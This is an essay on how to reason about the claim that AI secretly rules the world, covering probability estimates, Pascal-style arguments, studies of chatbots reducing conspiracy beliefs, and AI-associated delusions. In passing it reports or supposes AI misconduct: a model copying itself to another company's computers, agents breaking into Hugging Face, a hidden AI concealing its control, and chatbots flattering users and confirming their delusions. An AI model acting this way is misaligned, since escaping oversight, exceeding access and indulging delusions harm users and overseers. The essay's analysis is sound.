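For AI to secretly control events, several things must all be true. The probabilities below are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Each is the chance that a step is true if all the steps above it are true.

| Step | Low input | High input |
|---|---|---|
| A system able to rule exists in secret | 0.1% | 5% |
| It acts on its own, without its makers' direction | 10% | 50% |
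| It has already gained decisive influence over major events | 1% | 20% |
| It conceals this from the people who would expose it | 10% | 50% |
| The world still looks as it does | 10% | 50% |
| All five (the product) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 800 |

The last step covers the evidence, such as the setbacks for AI companies in 2026. Strictly, you would also divide the product by the overall probability that the world looks as it does. But if the world would certainly look this way without an AI ruler, the overall probability is above 99 per cent even with the high inputs, so dividing by it barely changes the result.

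The high inputs are generous, because a system able to run the world would have to be far more capable than the systems METR studied at Anthropic. A credence of 1 per cent would require even more generous inputs.

The probability in each row should assume that the earlier steps are true, but people often forget this. The fourth row, for example, is the probability that an AI that had already gained control of major events would hide what it does for years. Such an AI would be unusually good at hiding, so the rate for AI systems in general would be too low. If that rate were 1 in 1,000, using it in place of the high input of 50 per cent would make the result 500 times too small.

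Your doubts about the inputs are also connected. If you have underestimated how capable a secret AI could be, you have probably set several rows too low at once. If you think it equally likely that all the low inputs are right or that all the high ones are, the correct estimate is the average of the two results, about 1 in 1,600. Averaging each row first and then multiplying gives about 1 in 14,000, which is too low because it treats the five doubts as independent.

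A sceptic can also make the probability misleadingly low by splitting a claim into more stages. If you split "gains decisive influence" into seven stages and give each an even chance, you get 1 in 128, even if the later stages would be easy for an AI that had managed the earlier ones.

Believers more often make the opposite mistake and forget that every added detail lowers the probability. Compare "an AI secretly rules" with "an AI that a defence contractor built in 2023 secretly rules through the central banks". Suppose that, if an AI rules, there is a 10 per cent chance that a defence contractor built it in 2023 and, if so, a 20 per cent chance that it works through the central banks. The longer claim is then 50 times less probable than the shorter one. It may still sound more convincing, because it explains how an AI could have come to rule. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman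 found that people often rank such claims the wrong way round, and called this the conjunction fallacy. silverjaanus's AGI, which misspells words on purpose and also encourages people to build data centres, is less probable than an AGI that merely keeps quiet.

### Small, but not zero

A credence of exactly zero would be a mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could raise it. You would have to reject even independently confirmed records of an AI giving orders to several governments. The credence also shouldn't stay fixed. As companies build more capable systems, the first row of the table will need a higher input, although building one wouldn't show that it had taken control.

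"About 0.125 per cent" would suggest a precision that nobody has. When a result rests on guesses, it's more honest to give a range, such as "somewhere below 1 in 800, and perhaps far below", and state the guesses behind it. A single number is fine for a die or a much-studied disease. A range can also be an evasion, since a person who says "between 0 and 100 per cent" has told you nothing. If you would act the same at the top of your range as at the bottom, you don't need to settle on a number.

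### What the credence changes

Investigating a claim is worthwhile only if you might find something. Roughly:

value of an investigation = credence × chance of finding the AI if it exists × value of finding it

Suppose your credence in the leaky version is 1 in 10,000, and an audit of the big AI companies would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing such a ruler if one existed. The audit then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, so the discovery would have to be worth more than 100,000 times the cost of the audit to justify it on its own. Exposing a secret ruler of the world might well be worth that. But the audit could also uncover a concealed model or an undisclosed use of AI in government, which are both far more likely and are reason enough to do it, and checking for a leaky ruler at the same time would add little to the cost.

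Under the total concealment version, there is no chance of finding the AI, so looking for it has no value, however much is at stake. Believing this version wouldn't help with any other decision either. You wouldn't know how to vote, for example, because you couldn't tell which party the AI preferred or whether the votes mattered. Someone who gives this version a credence of 1 in 1,000 therefore has the same reasons for action as someone who gives it 1 in a billion.

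### Tiny chances and vast stakes

Someone might object that the stakes are too high to ignore even a tiny chance. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who doubt God's existence should still try to live as believers, because they would give up something finite for the chance of an infinite reward. A believer in hidden AI rule could argue that 8 billion people may have lost control of their future. Even at 1 in 100 million, that comes to:

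8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80 people

So resisting the AI would deserve as much effort as a project that was certain to free 80 people.

The calculation leaves out the chance that resistance would work. If your campaign had a 1 in a million chance of overthrowing a superhuman ruler, the figure of 80 people would fall to 0.00008.

A Pascal-style argument for campaigning against a hidden AI also assumes that you know the campaign would help. Critics of Pascal's wager point out that a different God might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. Likewise, a hidden AI might be preventing a war, and destroying its data centres could start it. Without information about the AI's aims, you can't tell whether your campaign would help or harm the world's 8 billion people.

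Another objection is that anyone can make such a demand by naming bigger stakes. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. If you give in to the mugger, you should also give in to the people who say that aliens or demons are in charge, and you'd soon run out of resources.

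We know neither how likely a perfectly hidden AI ruler is nor what would reduce the risk, and that is a better reason to set the possibility aside than the smallness of any probability we might assign it. Some philosophers conclude that we should ignore probabilities below some threshold, but it is hard to say where the threshold should be, and ignoring every tiny probability would be a bad habit. The chance of dying on a short car journey is well under one in a million, yet it makes sense to wear a seat belt, because we know from many real crashes roughly how big the risk is and that seat belts reduce it.

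### Setting a theory aside for practical reasons

The particularist philosopher Lee Basham thinks people set aside some theories of global conspiracy for practical rather than evidential reasons. Plotters powerful enough to run the world could also control what the rest of us find out, so evidence can't rule out these theories. But we couldn't do much about such plotters either, so we reasonably get on with our lives.

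Basham's argument fits the total concealment version well. It justifies ignoring the theory, but not claiming that someone has disproved it. The argument is also compatible with a low credence, which in the five-step estimate comes mainly from how many things must all be true.

Practical reasons can also distort people's judgement. Räikkä and Basham (2018), in *Conspiracy Theory Phobia*, compare someone who hears a disturbing conspiracy theory to a diner with an egg allergy. The diner wants a lot of reassurance before accepting that a dish has no egg, but will accept that it has egg on the waiter's vague recollection, because eating egg by mistake is much worse than needlessly avoiding the dish. Similarly, people who believe a false conspiracy theory can lose friends and their reputation, while those who reject a true one lose little, since most other people rejected it too. People can therefore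 benefit from demanding a great deal of evidence, though Räikkä and Basham warn that reasoning this way carries a considerable risk of false conclusions.

The harms are different for society as a whole. If an engineer notices that a model has been copying itself to another company's computers, and everyone she tells laughs because it sounds like a film, the people at risk get no warning. Räikkä and Basham call it "conspiracy theory phobia" when people mock a theory or dismiss it without weighing the evidence. They accept that the burden of proof is on the accuser, and they recommend that laypeople facing a complicated dispute should often form no belief. That is good advice for a disputed claim about one company, but people with no settled belief about whether AI secretly controls events should still give the claim a low credence.

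### Acting on a small credence

Someone who suspects that AI secretly rules can't name in advance what would change her mind until she says exactly what she is claiming. "AI controls things" is too vague to check, but she could check a claim like "An AI has chosen the winner of most large defence contracts in my country since 2024" against documents from that period. She could add that she'll drop the claim if the records show that officials often overruled the software's recommendations.

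She will also learn more from a specific anomaly than from the state of the world in general. Suppose hundreds of people receive almost identical letters refusing them a disability benefit. She can ask which software drafted the letters and who approved them, and compare them with letters from before the agency bought the software. She might find an undisclosed AI or a template from 2009, and either answer would be useful to the people who received the letters.

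Her actions should be in proportion to her credence, so at 1 in 800 or less they should be legal, easy to undo and take little time or money. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that in 2020, people who believed 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus carried out scores of arson attacks on telecoms equipment in Europe and North America. An attack on a data centre could kill someone, and it would not stop an AI ruler that had copies elsewhere.

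Sceptics also have a responsibility not to dismiss documented AI incidents along with claims of hidden AI rule. Räikkä and Basham suggest that fantastical claims, such as the one that interdimensional lizard people secretly rule the planet, put people off more mundane claims that have better evidence. Claims of hidden AI rule could likewise put people off reports of what AI systems have actually done. This would help an AI company that preferred questions about Skynet to questions about a break-in by its agents. Trump dismissed warnings about rogue AI in remarks that Dow criticises in The Skeptic, but OpenAI itself reported what its agents had done at Hugging Face.

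### Conversations that change minds

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that conversations with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The study involved 2,190 believers and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each person described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned some to a conversation in which the AI tried to refute that evidence, and the rest to a conversation about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes on average.

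In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 per cent among people who discussed their theory and by 1 per cent among the others. In the second, it fell by 19 and 3 per cent. More than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so they no longer leaned towards believing it. The effect in that experiment had not faded noticeably after ten days or after two months. The effect was weaker among people who distrusted AI or institutions, and they probably include most people who think that an AI runs the institutions.

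Those figures come from the original paper, whose data later needed correcting. In 2026 the journal Science published a warning about the paper, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and they still put the reduction at about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

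Later studies tested how far the effect extends. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Little was known about the first gunman, so the AI relied less on facts and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions. On a 100-point scale, belief fell only about 7 points more than in a group that discussed something unrelated. A month after the Kirk experiment, people who had debated their theory scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, including the belief that hidden groups control world events. Of all these results, this small effect is the closest to the question of hidden AI rule. The conversations made no significant difference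 to beliefs about a more recent attack on a church.

A believer in hidden AI rule could read these results as a demonstration of the AI's power, because a machine talked to thousands of people for a few minutes and made them less suspicious, as a secret ruler would want. One critic quoted in Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024) said the chatbot itself might become the subject of conspiracy theories.

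The believer is right that an AI's ability to persuade people doesn't make it truthful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In their first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. People also found the AI more informative when it promoted the theory. In a later experiment, instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds.

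But these results don't suggest that an AI is protecting itself. The researchers chose the direction each time and the AI followed it, as you would expect of a tool. A chatbot controlled by a secret AI ruler would probably do the same when the theory wasn't about the ruler, so the experiments hardly change the odds that such a ruler exists.

People who distrust chatbots can check a chatbot's claims against books and people they already trust. In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true, according to NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*. Another experiment, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people thought the AI was human. The facts seem to matter more than who presents them. A well-informed friend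 might therefore do just as well, though friends rarely have every fact ready.

### Delusions that involve AI

Illness leads some people to believe that an AI controls events, and they need a different kind of help than people who have made a mistake in reasoning do. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review from June 2026, describes psychosis as a clinically significant distortion of reality, mainly as delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis", the popular name for cases that involve chatbots, is not a formal diagnosis.

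The best figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. They searched the records of 215,712 of its mental health patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their condition and their grip on reality, as Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports. That is about 1 patient in 7,700, which is probably an undercount because doctors who never ask about chatbots won't write about them. The figure also doesn't measure how common such cases are among the general public.

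In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot amplified already distorted ideas. It was the object of the delusion in six, seemed to trigger symptoms in a previously healthy person in three, and helped build the harmful story in one. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61 per cent of the cases were people in their first episode of psychosis. The clinicians made a separate group for patients who mentioned AI in their delusions but had no confirmed contact with a chatbot. So a person can have a delusion about AI without a chatbot's encouragement.

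Nobody yet knows whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who weren't already vulnerable, according to a review of 20 press reports of such cases by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London (reported in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*). He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", partly because there is no evidence linking chatbots to other symptoms such as hallucinations. In some of the cases, the chatbot suggested that the user was in contact with a cosmic being that spoke through it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such cases arise when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot that flatters them and makes things up.

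Delusions about unseen control can also involve familiar technology. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that social media or their phones were reading their thoughts, or choosing content to harass them. Recommendation software does select posts for each user based on their past activity, so the belief starts from something true.

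You can't diagnose someone from the claim alone. A man who heard on a podcast that an AI runs the world and repeats it at dinner may simply be wrong. If he can give his reasons, consider other explanations and go to work the next day, you can argue with him as you would with anyone else. Calling him mad would be rude and a poor argument. It's more worrying if he thinks the AI is sending messages meant only for him, stops sleeping, or becomes too frightened to leave the house.

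In that case he should see a doctor soon and not rely on a chatbot in the meantime. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted the medical advice he was given.
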